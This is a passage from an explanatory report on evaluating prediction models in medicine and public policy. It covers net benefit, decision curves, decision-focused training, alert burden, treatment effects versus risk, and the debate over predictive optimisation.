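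Accuracy counts a missed case and a false alert as equally bad, which amounts to a threshold of 50%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, ICML (on machine learning) and FAccT (on fairness and accountability), where more than half of the papers used it. Accuracy can fall even when a model improves. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's calibration, log loss improved, but accuracy at the 10% threshold got worse.

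Log loss, the logarithmic loss that many models minimise in training, is a better guide. Flores and colleagues restate an old result that connects it to decisions. If $R(c)$ is the average cost of the errors that people make when they use the model with threshold $c$, then

$$\text{log loss} = \int_0^1 \frac{R(c)}{c\,(1-c)}\,dc$$

Log loss is therefore a weighted total of the cost of errors at every possible threshold, including many that nobody would choose.

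This matters in practice for tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer. Experts disagree about how high a woman's risk should be before she takes it, and the thresholds in use are 1.66%, 2% and 3%. Flores and colleagues compared four risk models, one of them trained with a 2% threshold in mind. That model had the worst overall log loss, at 0.193 against about 0.155 for the others. When they counted only thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, it had the lowest loss, at 0.0123 against 0.0153. A developer who chose by overall log loss would have rejected the best model for deciding who should take tamoxifen.

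### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit puts the threshold into the score. For $n$ patients, with $TP$ true alerts, $FP$ false alerts and threshold $p$,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the harm of a false alert relative to the benefit of a true one. At a threshold of $p = 10\%$ it is 1/9, so nine false alerts cancel out the benefit of one true alert.

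Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will have an emergency. Model A flags 200 patients, including 80 of the 100 who will have an emergency. Model B flags 400, including 95 of the 100. The vendor has fixed the cut-offs, so each model flags the same patients whatever threshold the ward prefers.

| | True alerts | False alerts | Accuracy | Net benefit at 10% | Net benefit at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
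| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Model A | 80 | 120 | 86% | 0.067 | 0.078 |
| Model B | 95 | 305 | 69% | 0.061 | 0.089 |
| Flag everyone | 100 | 900 | 10% | 0 | 0.082 |

At a 10% threshold, model A's net benefit is 0.080 − 0.120/9 = 0.067, equivalent to catching 67 emergencies per 1,000 patients with no false alerts. Model B catches more emergencies, but the harm from its extra false alerts outweighs the benefit of those catches. At 2%, one true alert offsets 49 false ones, and B has the higher net benefit. Flagging everyone also beats A at 2%, so a ward that cares this much about missed emergencies would do better checking every patient than using A. Accuracy ranks flagging nobody first, whatever the ward's priorities.

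*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) explains such results with two checks. A model does better than flagging nobody if the event rate among the patients it flags is above the threshold. It does better than flagging everyone if the event rate among the patients it does not flag is below the threshold. At a threshold of 2%, Model A does worse than flagging everyone, because 20 of the 800 patients it leaves unflagged have an emergency, a rate of 2.5%. Model B does better than flagging everyone, because 5 of its 600 unflagged patients have an emergency, a rate of 0.8%. The first version of the Epic sepsis model would do better than having no alert only at thresholds below 12%, because 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

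B flags 200 more patients than A and catches 15 more emergencies, a rate of 7.5%. By the same reasoning, B is better at thresholds below 7.5% and A is better above it.

A decision curve is a graph of net benefit against the threshold, with a line for each model, one for treating everyone and one for treating nobody. Vickers and colleagues draw one for a made-up study of prostate biopsy. Their model has the highest line except at thresholds below 2% or 3%, where a biopsy for every man is slightly better. They stop the graph at 20% because they think it unreasonable to require a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. They also warn against using the curve to choose the best threshold, which they call a frequent misunderstanding. Researchers should first use the harms to set the range of reasonable thresholds, and then see which line is highest within it.

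A model may improve on treating everyone by less than its AUC might lead a hospital to expect. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91. At the 10% threshold, it flagged 414 of the 434 women with cancer and 164 of the 460 without it, which gives a net benefit of 0.443, compared with 0.428 for advanced surgery for all 894 women. The gain is worth having and is equivalent to about 13 fewer unnecessary advanced operations per 100 women, with no more cancers missed. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate cancer model that had a lower net benefit than a biopsy for every man at elevated risk, because it underestimated the risk of cancer.

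### Training on the quality of the decision

Net benefit scores a model after training. It is also possible to put the cost of the decision into the training objective. In the ordinary approach, known as predict-then-optimise, developers train a model to make its prediction errors small, and a separate program then picks the best action for the predicted values. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, proposed training on regret instead, which is the cost of the chosen action minus the cost of the action that would have been best in hindsight:

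$$\text{regret} = c^\top w^*(\hat{c}) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

Here $c$ is the list of true costs, $\hat{c}$ is the list of predicted costs, and $w^*$ gives the lowest-cost decision for any list of costs. Suppose a driver chooses between two routes. Route 1 always takes one hour. Route 2 takes 0.8 hours today, but the driver sees only a prediction of that time.

| Predicted time for route 2 | Squared error | Route chosen | Regret | SPO+ loss |
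|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.05 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction of 0.30 has the largest squared error of the four but loses the driver no time, while the prediction of 1.05, which is much closer to the truth, loses the driver 12 minutes.

Regret is hard to train on, however. The small adjustments that training makes to a model usually leave the decision, and so the regret, unchanged. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore use a substitute, or surrogate loss, called SPO+:

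$$(2\hat{c} - c)^\top w^*(c) - (2\hat{c} - c)^\top w^*(2\hat{c} - c)$$

The costs $2\hat{c} - c$ double the model's error. SPO+ measures how much worse the truly best action is than the lowest-cost action under these costs. With the error doubled, a prediction of 1.10 hours for route 2 becomes 1.40 hours. Route 1 takes 1 hour, so the loss is 0.4. The loss is never lower than the regret, and it falls gradually as the prediction improves. At a prediction of 0.95, the driver chooses the right route but only narrowly, so the loss is still 0.1.

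Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that minimising SPO+ also minimises expected regret if the distribution of costs is known, continuous and symmetric about its mean. Skewed costs, such as hospital bills, don't meet the symmetry condition. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) extended the guarantees to models trained on a limited number of cases.

Researchers now call this approach decision-focused training. It helps most when the model is too simple for the data. In *Decision-Focused Learning*, Liu (2026) fits straight lines to travel times that depend on a measure $x$ of weather and traffic. The line with the smallest squared error fits well overall but leads to the wrong route when $x$ is between about 1 and 4. Another line fits worse but leads to the right choice nearly every time, because its errors fall where they don't affect the decision. In Elmachtoub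 and Grigas's simulations, a linear model trained with SPO+ outperformed a random forest, a much more flexible method.

Liu explains that ordinary training usually learns faster if the candidate models include the true relationship, because regret discards much of the information in the data. Decision-focused training can also take far more computation, since the program may have to solve the decision problem repeatedly. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) reduces how often it must do so, and *PolyStepOR* (2026) addresses problems in which finding the best decision takes too much computation even for the training cases.

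The best field evidence comes from India, where the charity ARMMAN sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and health workers can phone only a few of them each week. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly divided 9,000 mothers into three groups. One group received no calls. In each of the other two, a model chose 300 mothers to call each week for six weeks. Compared with no calls, the calls reduced the loss of listeners by 10% when the model had ordinary training and by 31% when it had decision-focused training.

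The size of that difference is uncertain. In an earlier trial with 23,003 mothers, ordinary training reduced the loss of listeners by 32%, about as much as decision-focused training did later. Listening is also a proxy for health, so even the more direct objective did not target health itself.

Decision-focused training can also produce predictions that mislead the people who read them. Elmachtoub and Grigas describe its output as "better" wrong predictions that lead the optimisation program to good decisions. That is harmless when only a program uses the predictions, but a doctor who reads "3%" on a screen will take it for an estimate of the patient's risk. The tamoxifen model trained for a 2% threshold has the same problem, because it performs worse at thresholds far from 2%. If users will see the number and apply their own thresholds, ordinary training followed by a calibration check is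 usually safer.

### When people disagree about the costs

All of these methods need someone to say how bad each error is, and patients differ about that. Vickers and colleagues contrast a patient with young children, who wants to find any cancer early, with an older patient who would rather avoid invasive procedures. Flores and colleagues note that men who all want to survive prostate cancer may still disagree about how much the side effects of treatment matter. The right threshold can also depend on a patient's other conditions. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people with liver disease, for whom statins (drugs that lower cholesterol) may be worth taking only at a higher risk of heart disease. A developer can't know every patient's preferences and conditions in advance, so any single threshold will be wrong for some patients.

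Vickers and colleagues reply that nobody can use a prediction without some threshold. If a model gives a risk of 40% and no one can say whether that is high or low, the number can't help anyone decide. Avoiding the question of costs therefore leaves the answer to the vendor's default setting or to each user's habits.

They also point out that people only need to agree on a range of reasonable thresholds. If one model has the highest net benefit throughout that range, patients with different values should all prefer it. In the ward example, staff can choose model A without settling their differences if their thresholds all fall between 8% and 20%, or model B if they all fall between 1% and 7%. If the thresholds run from 2% to 10%, the choice depends on whose values count, and the staff have to discuss those values.

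Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues explain why an unweighted average of net benefit over the range of thresholds can mislead when no model is best at every threshold. Suppose half the patients have a threshold of 10% and little at stake either way, while the other half have a threshold of 11% and face a life-or-death decision. An unweighted average ignores that difference, so the researchers give more weight to thresholds where both the benefit of a true alert and the harm of a false one are large. In their tests on heart disease models, the weighted scores mostly agreed with simpler ones, partly because the same models did well across the whole range. They also caution that decision curves assume a model works equally well for people with different thresholds. That may not be true of patients with liver disease.

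Another reply is to show a calibrated probability and let the doctor and patient choose the threshold together. This suits a decision like tamoxifen, where there is time to talk. The model must then be well calibrated at every threshold they might choose. This approach doesn't work for a ward alert, which has to interrupt the nurse at a set level of risk. For such alerts, the hospital can at least write down the ratio of harms used to set the threshold, so that staff can challenge it.

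### Alert burden

Net benefit gives every false alert the same weight, whether it is the first of a shift or the fortieth. But false alerts may also make staff less likely to respond to true ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how overriding (dismissing an alert without following it) can become a habit, and reports override rates above 90% for some medication alerts. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug interaction warnings, depending on the health system. The review also describes a medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which turned out to be clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it to send 75% fewer alerts, and staff accepted the new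 version more readily.

A high override rate doesn't prove that staff have stopped paying attention. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, lists duplicate messages, known exceptions and sound clinical judgement among other possible reasons. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The reason they gave most often was that they would measure the blood pressure again, which is sensible.

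*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes could make common painkillers riskier. Clinicians overrode 37% of the warnings overall, 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. The published counts imply that they overrode 60% of the warnings for patients who had used such painkillers before and 4% of those for other patients. This pattern looks more like judgement than alert fatigue, although the judgement may have been wrong.

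Direct evidence that more alerts reduce attention is weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a UK study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who got fewer than 10. The study compared different nurses at one point in time, so busier wards might explain the difference, and it relied partly on the nurses' own reports. Some of the alert burden comes from faulty rules, not the threshold. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant for staff admitting patients to hospital that also interrupted outpatient clinicians when they opened a patient's record.

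Even a modest loss of attention to alerts can change which model is better. Suppose nurses act on all of model A's alerts but skip some of model B's at random. At the 2% threshold, B's net benefit is 0.089 multiplied by the share of its alerts they act on, so it drops below A's once they skip more than about 13%. A hospital can estimate that share by running the alert on a few wards and recording which alerts lead to a check.

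Staff time can also limit how many alerts a ward can act on, whatever the ratio of harms. If the ward can check only 200 of the 1,000 patients, it can't act on all 400 of model B's alerts. In that situation, Flores and colleagues recommend comparing models by how many of each one's 200 highest-risk patients have the outcome. The ranking of models A and B might then reverse again, since B's top 200 could include more or fewer emergencies than A's 80.

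## Checking that acting on the prediction improves the outcome

Even with a sound label and a well-chosen threshold, the ward alert only predicts which patients will go to intensive care. The threshold formula counts the benefit of calling a doctor as equal for every patient heading for an emergency. If the benefit varies, the patients at highest risk may not be the ones a call would help most.

### Risk under past care and the effect of an action

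Statisticians give each patient two potential outcomes. $Y(1)$ is what would happen if someone acts, and $Y(0)$ is what would happen if nobody does. Only one of them ever occurs. The treatment effect for patients with facts $x$ is the average difference between the two:

$$E[Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x]$$

An ordinary model estimates $E[Y \mid X = x]$ instead, which is the average outcome under whatever treatment past patients happened to get. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk assessment*, call this the risk "under current care". It can differ a great deal from the risk without treatment, as in this made-up ward with three types of patient:

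| Type | Risk without a call | Risk with a call | Past patients who got a call | Risk in the records | Reduction from a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 56% | 50% | 58% | 4 points |
| B | 40% | 10% | 90% | 13% | 30 points |
| C | 20% | 15% | 0% | 20% | 5 points |

A model trained on the records will rank type A first and type B last, although type B gains by far the most from a call. Type B looks safe because nurses nearly always called a doctor for these patients. If nurses stop calling because the model gives type B a low score, the risk for these patients will rise from 13% to 40%.

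### Pneumonia and asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a very similar case from a large pneumonia project in the mid-1990s. The aim was to predict each patient's chance of dying, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, also safer. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up a weight for each fact about the patient.

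The researchers also tried a program that learned readable rules, though it was less accurate than the neural networks. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS talk abstract, the researchers asked the project's doctors about the rule, and the doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. They regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals admitted these patients at once, often straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017), a set of lecture slides, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

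The rule correctly predicted deaths under the care that hospitals were then giving, but using it to decide who could safely go home would have been dangerous, because it would have taken away the treatment that kept these patients alive. A test on held-out patients could not reveal this danger, since they had received the same care. Learning the pattern even improves a model's score on such a test.

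The neural networks had almost certainly learned the asthma pattern too. The team could have corrected them for asthma, for example by deleting that input, but it had no way of knowing what else needed correcting. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also get intensive treatment, so a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression for use with patients, despite its lower accuracy. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the weight it gave asthma and change it.

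Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a method that is both readable and accurate. It adds up one curve $f_j$ for each fact and one surface $f_{ij}$ for each of a few pairs of facts:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of death. A doctor can look at a plot of each term. Caruana and colleagues fitted the model to 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients, 11% of whom died. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The model showed the asthma pattern again, as well as two patterns that the 1990s project had missed, in which chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain each appeared to lower the risk. They suspected that early and aggressive care was again the cause, and proposed that experts delete or redraw such terms before anyone uses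 the model on patients.

Whether the model needs this repair depends on its use. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), another set of slides, describes the unrepaired version as good for health insurers. An insurer may only want to forecast deaths under usual care.

Editing the model by hand only partly solves the problem, however. Deleting the asthma term gives these patients the same score as otherwise similar people, when their risk without hospital care is probably much higher. An expert who redraws the term instead has to find the right value outside the data. Related inputs, such as chronic lung disease, may carry part of the same pattern. Experts will also correct only the patterns that strike them as wrong, so false but plausible ones will remain. Caruana and colleagues warn that the model is based on correlations and that its curves would change if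 someone retrained it with different inputs.

### Why adding treatment to the model is not enough

Comparing a model's predictions with a "treatment" input switched on and off does not reliably show the treatment's effect. Van Geloven and colleagues illustrate this with PREDICT, a set of heart risk equations based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a certain woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing the medication input to "no" lowers the prediction to 8%, but it would be unwise for her to stop taking the medication. The likely reason for the difference is confounding, in which something affects both the treatment and the outcome. Earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which were not in the model, led doctors to prescribe the medication and also raised the risk of heart disease.

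Adding more inputs can make matters worse. A study of 17 million UK health records found a lower risk of death from covid-19 among current smokers than among non-smokers, after adjusting for respiratory disease and other conditions. Smoking causes respiratory disease, so the adjustment removed part of the harm from smoking. The researchers had warned against reading the result causally, but it nearly led French policymakers to exclude smokers from measures to shield vulnerable people.

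Other developers train only on people who had the treatment, or on people who did not. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted death among patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Every study used only patients who had received ECMO, yet the stated main aim of 11 of them was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Such data contain no information about what happens to patients without the machine.

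Ignoring treatment altogether recreates the asthma problem. UK doctors use a model called QRISK3 to decide who should take statins. The model does not account for statins that people started during the ten years of follow-up, so some people may have a low score because similar patients later took the drug.

### Accurate models that do harm

In the pneumonia project, somebody noticed the problem before the model reached patients. Van Amsterdam, Van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that monitoring accuracy after deployment may not reveal a problem that people have missed.

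They consider a model $f$ that predicts an outcome from a single yes-or-no fact $x$. The outcome may be good, such as survival, or bad, such as a heart attack. Before deployment, the hospital treats either everyone or nobody (policy $\pi_0$). Afterwards, it treats only the patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold $\lambda$ (policy $\pi_f$).

- A model is **self-fulfilling** if it ranks patients at least as well after deployment as before: $\text{AUC}(\pi_f) \geq \text{AUC}(\pi_0)$.
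- A model is **harmful** if some group has worse outcomes under the new policy. For a good outcome $Y = 1$, this means $p_f(Y=1 \mid x) < p_0(Y=1 \mid x)$, where $p_0$ and $p_f$ are the probabilities before and after deployment. For a bad outcome, the inequality is reversed.

The paper's main result is that a model can predict accurately and still harm patients when people act on its predictions, and that this doesn't require unusual conditions. Its example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has severe side effects, so a hospital that has been treating everyone decides to treat only those expected to live longest. A model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Fast-growing tumours are more deadly, so the hospital stops treating them, even though they are the ones that respond to radiotherapy.

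Suppose there are 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. Of those with slow tumours, 70% survive whether or not they are treated. Of those with fast tumours, 50% survive with treatment and 30% without it.

| | Before (everyone treated) | After (only slow tumours treated) |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors with fast tumours | 50 | 30 |
| Overall survival | 60% | 50% |
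| Share of survivors who had slow tumours (sensitivity) | 70/120 = 0.58 | 70/100 = 0.70 |
| Share of deaths among those with fast tumours (specificity) | 50/80 = 0.63 | 70/100 = 0.70 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

With only two possible predictions, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Twenty more people die under the policy, but the model's AUC rises because the difference in survival between the two groups has grown. The reverse policy, treating only fast tumours, would have kept survival at 60% and spared 100 people a useless treatment.

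The opposite can happen too. Suppose that without a preventive drug, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack. Doctors give the drug to the high-risk group, which halves their risk. Heart attacks fall from 50 to 30, but the model's AUC also falls, from 0.70 to 0.60, because the two groups' risks are now closer. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would withdraw a policy that was preventing 20 heart attacks.

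Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in each case:

| Predicted outcome and who gets treatment | Policy before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outcome, treat high predictions | Treat nobody | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Bad outcome, treat high predictions | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Good outcome, treat high predictions | Treat nobody | Beneficial | Harmful |
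| Good outcome, treat high predictions | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The preventive drug is in the first row and the radiotherapy policy is in the last. The same change in AUC can mean benefit or harm, depending on the earlier policy and on whether the outcome is desirable. In simulations with treatments that help on average, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the treatment effect was similar in both groups.

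They also prove a result about calibration. If a model is calibrated on past data and remains calibrated after deployment, then for each group either the treatment did not change or the change had no effect on the outcome:

$$\pi_0(x) = \pi_f(x) \quad \text{or} \quad p(Y(1)=1 \mid x) = p(Y(0)=1 \mid x)$$

They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This is true for the predicted outcome, but the model may still improve other outcomes. If the hospital had stopped treatment only for the slow tumours, the survival predictions would have stayed correct and 100 people would have avoided the side effects.

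In this simple setting, loss of calibration can even reveal the harm. The model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% survived after deployment. This drop is evidence of harm only if nothing else has changed, and in a real hospital, staff, patients and other treatments change all the time.

The theory covers only one yes-or-no fact, a rule that everyone follows, and a past in which the hospital treated everyone or nobody. Few wards are like that, and doctors often depart from the advice they receive, so the table is not a reliable test for a real system. It does show that we can't tell from accuracy after deployment whether a model is helping. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a low AUC like the one outside researchers found for the first Epic sepsis model might partly reflect successful treatment. Anyone using that defence would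 need evidence that staff acted on the alerts and that patients did better.

### Predicting what each action would do

Van Geloven and colleagues want developers to name the treatment decision first and then predict the outcome under each option, which researchers call prediction under intervention. On the ward, this means estimating a patient's risk both if the nurse calls a doctor and if the nurse does not.

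The data must show who received the treatment, when it started and stopped, and what influenced the decision to treat. A record that someone "takes statins" is not enough, because starting a drug today differs from having taken it for years.

The developer models the outcome under each action by estimating $E[Y(0) \mid X]$ and $E[Y(1) \mid X]$ separately. Doing this with data from ordinary care requires several assumptions, which Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) set out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. Two of them are that the recorded action is the same as the one now under consideration, and that treating one person does not affect another's outcome. The second fails on a ward if calling the only doctor to one patient takes the doctor away from another.

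The data must also have overlap, meaning that every type of patient had some chance of each action. In the ward example, no patient of type C got a call, so the hospital could not have learned their 15% risk from its records. If hospitals had admitted every pneumonia patient with asthma, no method could have estimated from that data how these patients would do at home.

The hardest assumption to justify is that the recorded facts account for everything that affected both the choice of action and the outcome. In symbols, this is $Y(d) \perp D \mid X$, which means that among people with the same recorded facts $X$, the action $D$ they received is unrelated to the outcome $Y(d)$ they would have had under any action $d$. The data cannot confirm this assumption, which fails if, for example, a nurse called the doctor because a patient looked grey and nobody wrote that down.

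One way to rely less on this assumption is to take the effect of treatment from randomised trials. Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, describe a model of this kind, which has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta^\top x + \beta_A a$$

where $a$ is 1 for treatment and 0 for none. The developer estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from patient records but fixes $\beta_A$ at the value from trials. That value must hold for the people who will use the model, and for people with the same facts $x$.

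When a model is used at repeated visits, it can also count a treatment's benefit twice. Suppose medication lowers a patient's blood pressure from 140 to 130. At the next visit, the model lowers the predicted risk once for the medication and again for the improved reading. Sperrin and colleagues avoid this by keeping the untreated reading of 140 in the model, which assumes that blood pressure would have stayed the same without the medication.

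Fixing an effect at its causal value can make predictions less accurate. In ordinary records, blood pressure medication often goes with higher risk, as in PREDICT, because sicker people take it. That association is useful for forecasting, but the developer has to give it up. Sperrin and colleagues tested their methods on the records of 4 million people in the UK. A version that could handle many treatments through their effects on risk factors such as blood pressure had an average gap of 0.005 between predicted and observed risk. They reduced the gap to 0.001 by using an ordinary model for the patient's risk at the first visit and a separate causal model for later changes. This method still depends on a correct diagram of which factors cause which.

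**Estimating the treatment effect.** The expected benefit of calling a doctor, for patients with the same data, is their predicted risk without a call minus their predicted risk with one. If a ward can call a doctor for only some patients, it gains most by starting with those who have the largest expected benefit. This estimate is usually less certain than a risk prediction, and developers cannot check it against individual outcomes because nobody sees the same patient both with and without a call.

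**Compare policies.** The last step is to estimate how patients would do, on average, under each rule for choosing whom to treat. The developer fixes the rules first and then applies them to people whose data played no part in building them. A common estimate of the average outcome under policy $\pi$ is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat\mu(x_i, \pi(x_i)) + \frac{\mathbb{1}[d_i = \pi(x_i)]}{\hat e(d_i \mid x_i)}\big(y_i - \hat\mu(x_i, d_i)\big)\right]$$

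The first term, $\hat\mu$, is the predicted outcome under the action $d_i$ the policy would choose. The second term corrects that prediction using people who received that action, with more weight on those who had a small chance $\hat e$ of getting it. The method is "doubly robust", meaning that with enough data the estimate is right if either the outcome model or the treatment model is. It still fails if an important cause is missing from both.

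More elaborate targeting doesn't always do better in this comparison. Acharva and Yener (2026), in *Conditional Average Treatment Effect Distillation for Hypothetical State-Intervention Targeting Under Budget Constraints*, estimated who would benefit most from a change in obesity, high blood glucose or smoking history if a programme could reach at most 70% of the people affected. They compared individual targeting by complex models with simple decision trees and with rules for a few broad groups. The best-scoring policy varied by problem, and none of the planned comparisons found a significant difference. The decision trees came close to the complex models they imitated, although some trees often differed from their models on people near the cut-off. These estimates are for hypothetical changes, such as never having smoked, and not for treatments a doctor could prescribe.

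Even good estimates may go unused. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the job programme with the greatest estimated benefit for each client. The caseworkers largely ignored it. A randomised trial is the right way to test whether a system improves outcomes in use.

### Helping those at highest risk or those who would benefit most

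Many public programmes select people by risk alone. This gives the most benefit if the people at highest risk are also those the programme helps most. Liu and colleagues describe a system that scored people claiming unemployment benefit from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to remain on it. Those with high scores had to attend employment and training services. The predictions were better than those of earlier models in other states, but the predicted time on benefit was generally unrelated to how much the services helped, so improving the predictions further would not have improved the choice of people.

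Cook County, which includes Chicago, once used risk scores to recommend which defendants to release under electronic monitoring before trial. Liu and colleagues estimate that monitoring reduced missed court dates slightly more among higher-risk defendants. They also estimate that the reduction was larger, on average, for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or white Hispanic defendants. A single risk cut-off therefore places some people under monitoring even though monitoring would improve court attendance more for others below the cut-off. Liu and colleagues consider this evidence too thin to determine policy, but they argue that a county that wants closer scrutiny of high-risk people should defend that choice on moral grounds rather than assume it is efficient.

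*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) used a mathematical model of causes, actions and measurements, and found that the measurements that best predict an outcome are almost never the best ones for choosing an action.

There are still good reasons to select by risk. A city may want its housing programme to serve the people in greatest need, even if others would gain more from it. Risk is also easier to estimate than benefit. And if an action works very well for nearly everyone, differences in its effect hardly matter. Liu and colleagues give the example of a Los Angeles programme that predicts who is about to become homeless and offers them a large cash subsidy. If the money almost always prevents homelessness, the programme only has to predict accurately who is at risk.

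### The critique of predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, treat the gap between prediction and benefit as a general objection to predictive optimisation, which they define as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making decisions about that person based on the prediction. *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) made a similar case about criminal justice. It argued that courts should use risk assessment to find out what would reduce a person's risk, with methods designed to identify causes.

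Wang and colleagues first examine the assumption that good predictions lead to good decisions. Two students may have the same predicted risk of dropping out, one because of poor marks and the other because of a planned move to another city. Tutoring might help the first student but not the second. The decision can also change the outcome. Setting higher bail for someone with a high predicted risk of reoffending may itself make reoffending more likely.

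Wang and colleagues add six further objections. The label may not match the goal, and new cases may differ from the training data. Social outcomes are hard to predict, error rates differ between groups, people cannot easily contest a decision, and some will change their behaviour just to get a better score. They checked all seven objections against eight widely used systems, including tools for bail, child protection, hiring and credit, and found at least some evidence for every objection in every system, though much of it was partial or circumstantial. They conclude that such systems are illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise, whereas at present critics usually have to prove harm.

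The main opposing argument comes from Kleinberg and others, whose work Wang and colleagues discuss. They argued that many policy problems need only a prediction, like the decision to carry an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't affect the rain, and everyone knows what an umbrella does, so a forecast is enough. Their main example was hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so the operation is largely wasted on someone who will soon die of something else. They estimated that giving the places of the riskiest 10% of Medicare patients to others would avoid 10,512 futile operations but delay surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

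Wang and colleagues reply that about four people would lose their place for each futile operation avoided, and that survivors differ in how much they gain from surgery. The prediction is relevant because an early death limits what anyone can gain from a new hip, but it gives little help in choosing among the patients who will live. Wang and colleagues accept that their objection is weaker if the hospital uses the model only to identify the riskiest 1%.

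Another reply is that the alternatives have faults too. Officials often write eligibility rules without testing them, and human judgement can be inconsistent and biased. Some systems that use predictions have also done well. At Georgia State University, a randomised trial of an advising programme guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. The trial tested the whole programme, so the advisers may have contributed as much as the predictions. But an early-warning system for school dropout in Wisconsin seems to have had little or no effect.

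The disagreement has narrowed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, whose many authors include all four from *Against Predictive Optimization*, accepts that prediction is sometimes enough and that selecting by risk can be justified. The remaining dispute is about how common such cases are and who has the burden of proof. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the critique applies less strongly to decision support when the score is one consideration among several. For example, a caseworker who knows that a student is moving away can disregard the score. Asking developers for evidence still seems reasonable in safety-critical settings, because they are better placed than patients to find out whether acting on a score helps.

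Wang and colleagues also suggest replacements. One is to use simple public categories, as US states did when they offered scarce covid-19 vaccines first to health workers and older people. Another is a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Because chance decides who gets the help, comparing the winners with the losers also shows how much good the help does, which addresses the problem of unknown treatment effects.

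## Fitting the advice to the person who decides

A good estimate of what each action would do helps a patient only if it leads someone to a better decision. The nurse on the ward may already know what the model predicts, or may know something that changes what the prediction means. A model's test score doesn't account for what the nurse knows, so the most accurate model may not be the one that improves decisions most.

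### Why a less accurate model can give better advice

Suppose a clinic has 60 routine cases and 40 hard ones, and can buy one of two models. The table gives the number of correct decisions.

| | Routine (60) | Hard (40) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 57 | 24 | 81 |
| Model A alone | 59 | 26 | 85 |
| Model B alone | 48 | 34 | 82 |
| Clinician on routine cases, A on hard ones | 57 | 26 | 83 |
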